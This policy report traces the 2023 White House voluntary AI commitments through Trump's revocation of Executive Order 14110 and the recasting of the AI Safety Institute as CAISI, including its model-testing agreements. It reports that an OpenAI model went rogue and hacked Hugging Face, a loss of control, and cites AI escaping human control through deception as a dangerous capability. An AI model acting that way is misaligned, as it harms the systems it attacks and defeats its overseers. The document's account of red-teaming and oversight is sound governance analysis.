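# The 2023 White House AI commitments after the 2025 change of administration

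## What the companies promised and what the government put behind it

The 2023 White House AI commitments are eight voluntary promises about the safety, security and trustworthiness of artificial intelligence. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Apple, made them to President Joe Biden's administration between July 2023 and July 2024. Donald Trump, who had vowed to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, succeeded him in January 2025. Soon after the November 2024 election, the news site FedScoop wrote in *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* that the change of administration could be a "stress test" for making AI policy through voluntary promises.

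Precise wording matters because it lets anyone see when a company has broken a promise. If the promise is vague, the company can argue that it did enough.

### The eight promises

The original text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Its drafters put two promises under safety:

1. Red-team major new models, with independent experts taking part. To red-team a system is to test it by trying to make it fail or do harm. Biden's later executive order, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), contains an official definition: a structured effort to find flaws, most often by dedicated teams using an adversary's methods. The companies agreed to pay particular attention to five things: help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons; help with cyberattacks; what a model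 can do once it has tools or controls physical equipment; whether it can copy itself; and societal harms such as discrimination.
2. Share information about dangerous capabilities, and about attempts to get around safeguards, with governments and with one another. Each company agreed to set up or join a forum for this. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced one, the Frontier Model Forum, soon after the first signing, according to the law firm Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023).

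Two more come under security:

3. Guard unreleased model weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. The companies agreed to limit access to staff whose jobs require it, to watch for insiders who might steal the weights, and to store them securely. The promise is about theft and leaks, so a company remains free to publish its weights on purpose.
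4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws, through bounties, contests or prizes, or by adding AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme.

The remaining four come under trust:

5. Give people a way to tell whether a picture, video or recording came from an AI system. One method is watermarking, which embeds a detectable signal in the content itself; another is provenance data, a record of where the content came from. The companies also agreed to build tools that check whether a given piece of content came from their own systems. Written text is outside this promise, and so are the default voices of AI assistants.
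6. Publish a report with every significant new model. Developers usually call such a report a system card or model card. It should cover the model's capabilities and limits, its suitable and unsuitable uses, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of safety tests, though companies may hold back findings about dangerous capabilities that they could not responsibly disclose.
7. Give priority to research on the risks AI poses to society, including bias, discrimination and loss of privacy. Here the companies also commit "generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams and to protecting children.
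8. Build advanced AI that helps with large problems such as climate change, cancer detection and cyber threats, and support education and training so that students and workers benefit from it.

The eight promises vary widely in how easily an outsider can check them. It is easy to see whether a company runs a bug bounty or published a report with a new model, but much harder to say what would count as failing to prioritise research or to support the fight against climate change. When Wang, Huang and colleagues set out to grade the signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, they found the wording often vague and had to split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, seven of them for public reporting alone, before they could score anyone. They also point out that, public reporting aside, the companies never undertook to publish evidence of what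 they had done, so a company could keep or break its promise on weight security without anyone outside knowing.

Another complaint is that the promises asked for little that was new. FedScoop reported that the firms would probably have worked on many of the areas anyway, and Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute did not consider the commitments "game-changing". This makes it harder to tell which promises survive a change of government. If a company would have red-teamed its models without making the promise, its red-teaming in 2026 is weak evidence that the promise still binds it. Wang and colleagues had the same worry and suggested that companies publish a report six months after signing, partly to show whether they had changed anything.

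### Who signed

The companies joined in three rounds. Seven joined at the White House on 21 July 2023. Eight more followed on 12 September, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple signed last, after launching its Apple Intelligence product, and the White House announced this on 26 July 2024.

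| Round | Signatories | Models in scope |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Those more powerful than any model then released |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | Those more powerful than the company's own best model |
| July 2024 | Apple | The White House did not specify |

Neither the White House nor xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ever publicly listed xAI as a signatory, and FedScoop could not establish whether the administration never asked or the company declined. xAI's first known agreement of this kind with a White House came under Trump. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists xAI among the signatories of the September 2026 accord.

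### Which models the promises cover

Where the promises in the July text mention particular models, they cover only generative models (those that produce text, images or sound) that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Models the public was already using on the day of the signing were therefore exempt from those promises.

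This limit applies to the promises about red-teaming, model weights, bounties, watermarking and public reports, which all refer to models or systems "in scope" or "within scope". It does not affect the promises on information sharing, societal research and great challenges, because those do not depend on any particular model.

The document does not specify whether "current" means July 2023 or the time of a model's release. If it means July 2023, the commitment covers every model stronger than GPT-4 and its contemporaries, which by now includes a great many. If it means the time of release, a company does not have to report on a strong model that is slightly behind the leader's. The list of 2023 models favours the first reading. The document also gives no measure of "overall more powerful", such as a test score or an amount of computing power.

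The second round of commitments changed which models were covered. Under the September version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), a model is in scope if it is more powerful overall than the most advanced model the same company has produced. This rule is stricter for a company behind the leaders. If its best model fell well short of GPT-4, the July wording would not cover its new models until one overtook GPT-4, whereas the September wording would cover the very next improvement. A company that has built no model of its own has no baseline for this comparison. Wang and colleagues noticed a related mismatch in that the administration asked some companies that largely do not develop models to protect model weights.

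The September text is also less demanding in places. It adds that companies would red-team and share information in ways consistent with privacy law and their contracts, and that they would attend to the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". It also recognises that companies with different roles have different responsibilities. The September signatories therefore accepted a rule that could cover more of their models but gave them more grounds for doing less about each one.

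It is unclear whether the change applied to the first seven companies. OpenAI, for example, republished the July wording on its website in *Moving AI governance forward*. Anyone who accuses a signatory of breaking its commitments first has to establish which text it accepted, and the public announcement does not make that clear for Apple.

### What the document left out

Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete", words that Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted a year later. Yet the document sets no penalty for breaking a promise, assigns nobody to check on the companies, and gives no dates by which they must account for their progress. The reports under the sixth promise are due only when a company releases a new model that is in scope, and they mostly concern the model and contain little about the company's progress on its other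 promises.

On the first day, the Associated Press reported, in a story that Fortune (2023) carried, that some of the promises called for outside oversight but didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, told NPR in an interview that Michigan Public (2023) carried that the administration would use "every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce the commitments, but also that it needed legislation. He told Axios that the president would ask Congress for more authority and resources to monitor the industry (*Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority*, 2023). His remarks strongly suggest that the administration knew its existing powers were weak.

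In their preface, the drafters described the commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the step was valuable but had to lead to binding regulation.

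The main argument for accepting promises was that binding rules would take longer. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), lawyers at DWT expected such rules to take a while to pass and thought the commitments offered "some measure of accountability" until then. Wang and colleagues grant that voluntary measures also let companies try different ways of meeting a goal without worrying about legal risk. But they warn that a company can take credit for a public pledge and change nothing. Without a monitor, the public has trouble telling such a company from one that kept its pledge.

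### Three supports

The administration did not leave the promises to stand alone. Ben Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped write the 2023 pledge and who has consulted for Anthropic and other firms, is one of the people whom Sanger (2026) quotes in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*. He and his colleagues recognised in 2023, he said, that "voluntary pledges alone would not be enough", and for that reason an executive order followed. In all, the administration added three things:

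- On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which by the White House's own account "built on the voluntary commitments" and which gave federal agencies a long list of tasks.
- In the same week the Department of Commerce announced the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI), a body within its standards agency, NIST, whose job was to develop standards for AI models and to test them.
- The White House itself kept watch, with meetings between senior officials and company heads and a pledge, which Wang and colleagues quote, to "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities".

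Each of these supports can fail without the others. A president can quickly revoke an executive order by signing another. An institute is harder to undo that quickly, but it can lose its budget or staff, or keep both and be given a different job. Attention is the most fragile because it can end without a formal decision. Officials can stop asking, and companies may stop volunteering answers. The supports do depend on one another somewhat. The trade publication MeriTalk, in *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute*, described the institute as a way to carry out duties that the order had given the Commerce Department, so revoking the order would remove part of the institute's reason for existing without necessarily closing it.

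A company can keep its promises after officials lose interest, or quietly stop while the order, the institute and the White House meetings are all still in place. Two of the people who spoke to FedScoop in late 2024 addressed different parts of the arrangement, and their predictions about federal pressure and company investment could both prove right. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution expected less federal pressure on companies to act in the public interest and thought safety would become a lower priority under Trump. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought companies were unlikely to stop investing in many of the areas the commitments covered.

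## What revoking Executive Order 14110 changed

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The order was the only support for the 2023 commitments that had legal force. Revoking it did not end the commitments, because the companies had not made them under the order.

An executive order is mainly an instruction from a president to federal agencies. To impose requirements on private companies, a president normally needs a power that Congress has already granted. Most of Biden's order therefore assigned tasks to agencies, and the part that applied directly to the companies relied on a much older law.

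### The duty to report

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president demand information from firms to find out whether American industry can support the national defence. In section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register carries in full, Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to use the Act to demand information from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This is a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is good at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to become good at them. Biden's examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons and escaping human control through deception.

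Companies had to report on:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they secured the training process;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected them;
- how the models did in red-team tests, and what the company had done to make them safer.

Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), a measure of the total computing used in training. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report those clusters. A cluster of exactly that capacity would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10²⁶ operations, and longer in practice because no cluster runs at its theoretical maximum.

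The companies' promises had contained no reporting threshold, but Biden's order set a high one. When the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024), it noted that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" and estimated that between zero and 15 companies crossed the thresholds for models and clusters. A company could therefore release a model that was stronger than GPT-4, and so covered by the July 2023 promises, without having to report it to the government.

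The red-teaming part of the duty closely resembled the first promise. Until NIST, the standards agency, issued testing guidance, companies were to report the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The first promise already covered all four, as well as societal harms, which the order's list omitted. The order set no pass mark and gave Commerce no power to hold back a model that did badly.

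The order's reporting duty added most to the promise to protect model weights, because it let Commerce ask how a company was keeping that promise. The public would have learned little, though, because the department intended to keep the answers confidential.

### The rule that Commerce did not finish

Commerce used the power at least once, on 26 January 2024, when its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The bureau proposed a rule on 11 September 2024 to make this reporting regular.

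Under that proposal, as published in the Federal Register, a company would notify the bureau every quarter if it had begun a training run above 10²⁶ operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would reply with questions about training, weights, red-team results and other safety matters, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that stopped such work would still have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters. The bureau estimated that complying would take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year.

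The deadline for public comments was 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, describes the rule as not yet final, based on a copy from mid-November. The rule seems to have still been a proposal when Trump took office and revoked the order behind it. It does not seem to have been formally withdrawn since, and the quarterly reports appear never to have begun.

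The bureau kept its legal authority to demand information after Trump revoked the order. That authority came from the Defense Production Act and Executive Order 13603, a 2012 order in which an earlier president delegated his powers under the act to Commerce. Neither is on Trump's list of revocations. Commerce could probably send another survey immediately if the administration wanted one, but it no longer has a president's instruction to keep collecting the information.

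### The tasks for agencies

Biden's order also directed agencies to work on subjects that the companies had promised to handle themselves. It gave NIST 270 days to write red-teaming guidelines and help make testing environments available. The companies' first commitment does not specify how much testing is enough, so outsiders could have compared a company's tests with a published method.

The order gave Commerce 240 days to report on ways to label and detect AI-made content, and then 180 days to write guidance. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies are run, then had another 180 days to tell them how to label the government's own material. If every step had taken its full time, the last would have been due in June 2025, five months after the revocation. The order's definition of watermarking included text, which the companies had left out of their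 promise, but none of these steps required a company to watermark anything.

The order assigned work on bias to many departments. The Labor Department was to publish guidance for federal contractors that use AI in hiring, and the housing department was to publish guidance on tenant-screening software. OMB was to set minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety, including checks for algorithmic discrimination. These tasks mostly concerned employers, landlords and officials who use AI, whereas the companies' promise to prioritise research on bias concerned the firms that build it.

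### Two orders in one week

Trump signed two orders in his first week that bear on Executive Order 14110, and people often confuse them.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Federal Register, 2025). The AI order is one line in a long list of Biden's orders and memoranda. Trump later gave the total as 78 in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The reasons stated in the January order concern diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy, and its text mentions AI only in the title of Biden's order.

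Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, also in the Federal Register (2025), gave the reasons that concern AI three days later. In it, Trump wrote that certain existing policies "act as barriers to American AI innovation", and that AI systems must be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Executive Order 14148 had already revoked Biden's order, as Trump confirmed in a letter to the Speaker of the House on 17 March 2025, the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). Executive Order 14179 is easily mistaken for the revocation because its opening section includes the words "This order revokes certain existing AI policies", but no clause in it revokes a named order, and section 5 refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110".

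In Executive Order 14179, Trump told three senior advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. If they found an action that might conflict with his policy of sustaining American dominance in AI, the agency had to suspend, revise or rescind it, or propose doing so, as far as the law allowed. OMB had 60 days to revise two of its memoranda as necessary, and the advisers had 180 days to produce an action plan.

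Revoking the order did not automatically erase all the work that agencies had done under it, which is why this review was needed. Guidance that an agency had already published could stay in place until the agency changed or withdrew it. Unfinished work was more vulnerable because it lost the president's instruction and deadline, although an agency could continue it if it had another legal basis and wanted to.

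### Why the promises outlasted the order

Fifteen of the sixteen signatories had made their promises before Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. The order mentions those promises only once, in section 11 on foreign policy, where Biden told the Secretary of State to encourage allies to support "voluntary commitments similar to those that United States companies have made". The order did not give the promises legal force or make them depend on it.

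Apple's commitment, like those of the other companies, did not depend on the order. Apple signed about nine months after the order was issued, so the dates alone don't establish this, but it too signed voluntarily, and the order contains no procedure for joining the commitments.

Revoking Executive Order 14110 did not cancel the companies' promises, even if Biden's White House treated the promises and the order as parts of a single policy. The review under Executive Order 14179 extended to "other actions taken pursuant to" the revoked order, but the promises came first, and by the White House's own account the order built on them. Trump's remedy was for agency heads to change or cancel what their agencies had done, and no agency head can rescind a company's public promise, because it is not an agency action. Only the companies could withdraw the promises, though Trump could end the government's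 interest in them.

### What the new administration said about them

Neither of the two January orders contains a sentence that withdraws, affirms or mentions the 2023 commitments.

The White House published the action plan that Trump had asked for, *America's AI Action Plan*, in July 2025. Its three pillars are faster innovation, AI infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan does not appear to mention the commitments either. Its recommendations on related subjects are for federal agencies, and they neither require companies to keep their 2023 promises nor release companies from them. According to the copy in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to handling AI risks that predates Biden's order. It also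 recommends that the government buy large language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".

*Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that the NIST framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation in the first place. It also reports that Trump put the purchasing recommendation into effect the same day, through an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. By then, "bias" had changed meaning in federal policy, from a harm that AI might do to people, listed alongside discrimination in the 2023 commitments, to the Trump administration's use of it for political slant in what a model writes.

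Policy on dangerous capabilities changed less. The plan calls for national security evaluations of AI through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's new name for AISI since June. The law firm Steptoe, in *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, interpreted most of the plan's safety ideas as guidance, standards and voluntary evaluations, but expected at least some new regulations on national security grounds. So the new administration, like the previous one, wanted the government to test powerful models but began without a general requirement that companies take part.

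Trump's silence about the commitments is weak evidence of what he thought of them. He criticised Biden's AI policies in general terms and could easily have included the commitments. But they placed no duty on the government, so he had nothing to revoke, and leaving them alone did not mean he endorsed them.

### The eight commitments against the order

In the table, "ended" means that the president's instruction ended. Documents that agencies had already published may have outlived it.

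| 2023 commitment | Counterpart in Executive Order 14110 | What became of the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Companies report test results to Commerce; NIST writes testing guidelines | Regular reports never took effect; government testing survived in another form, as voluntary evaluations through CAISI |
| 2. Sharing information on dangers | The same reports, which go to the government but not to other companies | Regular reports never took effect |
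| 3. Protecting model weights | Companies report who holds the weights and how they protect them | Regular reports never took effect |
| 4. Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | None | Not applicable |
| 5. Marking AI-made content | Commerce studies the methods and writes guidance; OMB tells agencies how to label government content | Ended; the last step was not due until June 2025 |
| 6. Public reports on new models | None that binds companies | Not applicable |
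| 7. Research on societal risks | Agency guidance on discrimination; funding for a privacy research network | Ended; federal policy on bias turned to political slant |
| 8. AI for large problems | A pilot scheme to share computing and data with researchers; new research institutes; tools for climate and energy | Ended as an instruction; programmes with their own legal basis and money could continue |

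The order had no real counterpart to the promises on bounties and public reports, so revoking it took nothing away from them. The closest it came on public reports was a line in which Biden encouraged independent regulators to consider clarifying what they expected of companies on transparency.

By contrast, the revocation ended the prospect of regular government checks on the promise to secure model weights. On 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department had also issued a rule that placed controls on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. Because that rule was part of the export regulations, withdrawing it took a separate decision. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that the department announced on 13 May that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies would have had to start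 complying with parts of it.

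## How the AI Safety Institute and its testing agreements were recast

Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 left the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) in place, as Meyer (2025) noted in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*. The institute remained part of NIST and still had agreements that let its staff test companies' models. Because it had never regulated anyone, the administration could keep it, and even expand its testing, while changing the tests' purpose and who saw the results.

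### The agreements of August 2024

NIST announced AISI's first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024 in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Under each agreement, AISI would receive the company's major new models before and after their public release. Its staff would study what the models could do, what risks they posed and how to reduce those risks. AISI also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

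Each agreement was a memorandum of understanding, which is not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) explained in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. A company could stop cooperating without a legal penalty and did not have to act on the testers' findings.

Even so, the agreements filled a gap in the 2023 commitments. The companies had promised to involve independent experts in red-teaming, but the text did not specify who those experts should be. Now a government tester could examine OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, when the companies could still fix a flaw before it affected the public. NIST said in its announcement that the evaluations would build on Biden's executive order and the voluntary commitments.

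In March 2025 Ben Buchanan, the former Biden adviser, said on a podcast that AISI also had a memorandum with xAI, which was not a known signatory of the commitments. According to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025), officials negotiated and signed the memorandum under Biden but never announced it. Axios could not establish whether xAI had let AISI test Grok 3, which it released in February 2025.

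### The first months under Trump

NIST's director left at the start of 2025, and Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the AI Safety Institute (AISI), announced her departure in early February. Later that month, at an international AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Axios reported in *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) that AISI's employees were not invited to the summit.

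On 19 February, news outlets reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The planned cuts targeted employees still on probation, who are much easier to fire, and AISI was so new that nearly all its staff were on probation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the policy as an existential threat to the institute but concluded by 6 March that the threat had not come true. Axios attributed the reprieve to resistance in Congress, support from the technology industry and the staff's technical skills.

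Testing continued during this period. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it said that AISI and the British institute had tested the model beforehand.

In April, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that Trump's directive to remove "ideological bias" from AI had begun to reach scientists at NIST and their outside partners.

There were signs, however, that the institute would survive in some form. At his confirmation hearing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick praised NIST's AI expertise and said he wanted "light-touch" standards like those in cybersecurity. In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte planned to reintroduce a bill that would rename AISI the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Britain had also dropped "safety" in February, when it renamed its own body the AI Security Institute and announced that the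 British institute would no longer work on societal issues such as bias.

### From AISI to CAISI

On 3 June 2025, Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and serve as industry's main point of contact with the government on testing. He complained that officials had long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. This was a strange complaint about AISI, because its agreements were voluntary.

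The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) contains six tasks for CAISI:

1. Help develop guidelines and voluntary standards for the security of AI systems.
2. Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security.
3. Assess American and adversary systems, the spread of foreign AI and the state of international competition.
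4. Look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including hidden backdoors.
5. Develop and run tests with other agencies, including the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence services.
6. Represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and help the United States dominate international AI standards.

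The table compares this list with NIST's description of AISI in August 2024.

| | AISI in 2024 | CAISI in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced AI | Help industry test and secure commercial AI, and enhance American innovation |
| Risks to test for | "A range of risk areas" | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
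| Basis for testing companies' models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Foreign AI systems | Not mentioned | Two of the six tasks |
| Work abroad | Joint feedback to companies with the British institute | Resist foreign regulation; seek American dominance in standards |
| Home | NIST | NIST |

Lutnick's Commerce Department dropped AI safety as a stated purpose and no longer left the range of risks open-ended. Of the five dangers listed in the first of the 2023 commitments, it kept cyberattacks and most of the weapons category, though it did not mention radiological weapons. It left out the other three: what a model can do with tools or physical equipment, whether it can copy itself, and societal harms such as discrimination.

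The words "such as" mean that CAISI could still test for dangers that aren't on the list. However, the department did not define "demonstrable". If it means that someone must already have shown that a model can do the harm, CAISI would start work on a new danger only after it had appeared. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Obernolte, quoted in FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, called this a "loss of control" that underscored how urgent CAISI's mission was. The incident made loss of control easy to demonstrate, though it was not among the department's examples in June 2025.

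In May 2026 NIST also removed "safety" from the name of the AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations that it had set up alongside AISI. NIST has kept some work on bias, as one of the consortium's six new task groups will study the bias and limitations of generative tools. FedScoop pointed out in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* that NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings or achievements, so it may be hard to tell what the group's work produces.

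### Testing under the new name

On 12 September 2025, three months after the renaming, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of its work with CAISI and the British institute.

OpenAI had given CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for users, and CAISI later red-teamed the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws and that OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI seems to have found the flaws after the release, which suggests that the 2024 agreements' provision for access after release was valuable too.

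In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic said it had given the testers several early versions of the filters that screen its models for misuse, internal documents on how its safeguards worked, and models with full protection and with none. One flaw the testers found led Anthropic to redesign part of its safeguards instead of fixing only that flaw. The testing covered Claude Opus 4 before its release in May 2025 and Opus 4.1 before its release in August, so the work continued through the renaming.

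Both companies had an interest in presenting the work as a success, but they also admitted to specific weaknesses in their own products, so the testing was probably real and useful. CAISI's share of the credit is less clear from their accounts. Anthropic mostly described the two institutes' findings together. OpenAI attributed its long campaign against biological misuse to the British institute, although CAISI had also evaluated its models' capabilities in biology and chemistry.

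In *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*, published on 25 September 2025, NIST presented the collaboration as a task that Trump had assigned through his AI Action Plan. The plan was only two months old, but NIST acknowledged in the same announcement that CAISI had been helping developers for a year. The announcement did not mention Biden's order or the 2023 commitments, to which NIST had tied the testing in 2024.

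### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 NIST announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements let CAISI test models before release, assess them afterwards and do related research with the companies.

By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST did not specify how many took place before release, which models they covered or when the count began.

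NIST also disclosed that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. A public model refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it may mainly measure how well it refuses. With weaker or no safeguards, testers can see what the model could do if someone got past them.

The new agreements support testing in classified settings, whereas the 2025 statement had assigned CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations. Evaluators from across the government may take part and give feedback through a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes. A company that signs one of these agreements may therefore be opening its model to far more of the government than NIST described in 2024.

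NIST had also renegotiated the two older agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to reflect Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that a spokesperson confirmed to Axios that these partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". NIST described xAI's agreement as new and did not explain what had become of the one officials had signed under Biden.

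In its two announcements, NIST named four of the sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. All four were in the first group that signed at the White House. The twelve companies it did not name had made the same promise about independent experts.

### Which terms are public

What outsiders know about the agreements comes mostly from press releases and the companies' own accounts. NIST does not appear to have published the memoranda themselves. It is public that they are voluntary, who signed most of them, that they cover testing before and after release, and that companies often remove safeguards for the tests. Several important terms are not public:

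- which models a company has to submit, and how long before release;
- what happens if CAISI finds a serious danger and the company wants to release the model anyway;
- who may publish the results;
- when an agreement ends, and how either side can leave it;
- what changed in the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

The renegotiation of the testing agreements is the change that matters most for the 2023 commitments. NIST gave its reasons for renegotiating but did not publish the old and new wording, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies now owe CAISI more access than they owed AISI, or less. They also can't tell whether the tests ever covered societal harms.

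By 11 May the Commerce Department's page announcing the new agreements showed an error message, and the link later redirected to CAISI's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while they completed an executive order on AI, according to a June Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The removal does not seem to have cancelled the agreements.

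### The White House takes control

The Wall Street Journal reported in the same article that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the new order into effect. CAISI continued to test models internally. Before that instruction, it had published some of its work under Trump, including an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

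The halt in publication was apparently meant to be temporary. Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, and CAISI had still not resumed publication in early November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

CAISI also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, and NIST's director became acting head, as MeriTalk reported in *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The Associated Press found that CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

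By then CAISI had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 29 September Trump had ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in most official documents. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) says the order changes very little in the immediate future.

A change in who supervises the center's staff may matter more. In October a White House official told The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House (Reuters, carried by CNA as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy. In November two former government officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently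 been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics of this arrangement fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both are possible, but while CAISI publishes nothing, the public would struggle to notice if someone softened its findings.

### Staff, money and influence

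CAISI's regular budget was $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, although the administration had given it more to do. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund.

Transformer estimates that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press put the British budget at about eight times CAISI's, but it counted only the $10 million of CAISI's funding. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

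CAISI's budget does not fully explain its weak position. Transformer credits it with some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. Yet CAISI was only marginally involved in 2026 when the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed, then approved, OpenAI's GPT-5.6. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision. In the New York Times at the end of September, Sanger likewise called the institute "a bit player" in the current debates about AI.

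Transformer also notes that the companies' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several flaws that the British institute found but none that CAISI found. This is suggestive, but some of CAISI's work may be classified, and companies may not publish everything testers tell them.

"Bit player" fairly describes CAISI's influence on decisions but understates its testing. In July 2026 Anthropic still listed CAISI among the outside organisations that had tested its models. CAISI also has a role in the administration's August 2026 framework for reviewing models before release.

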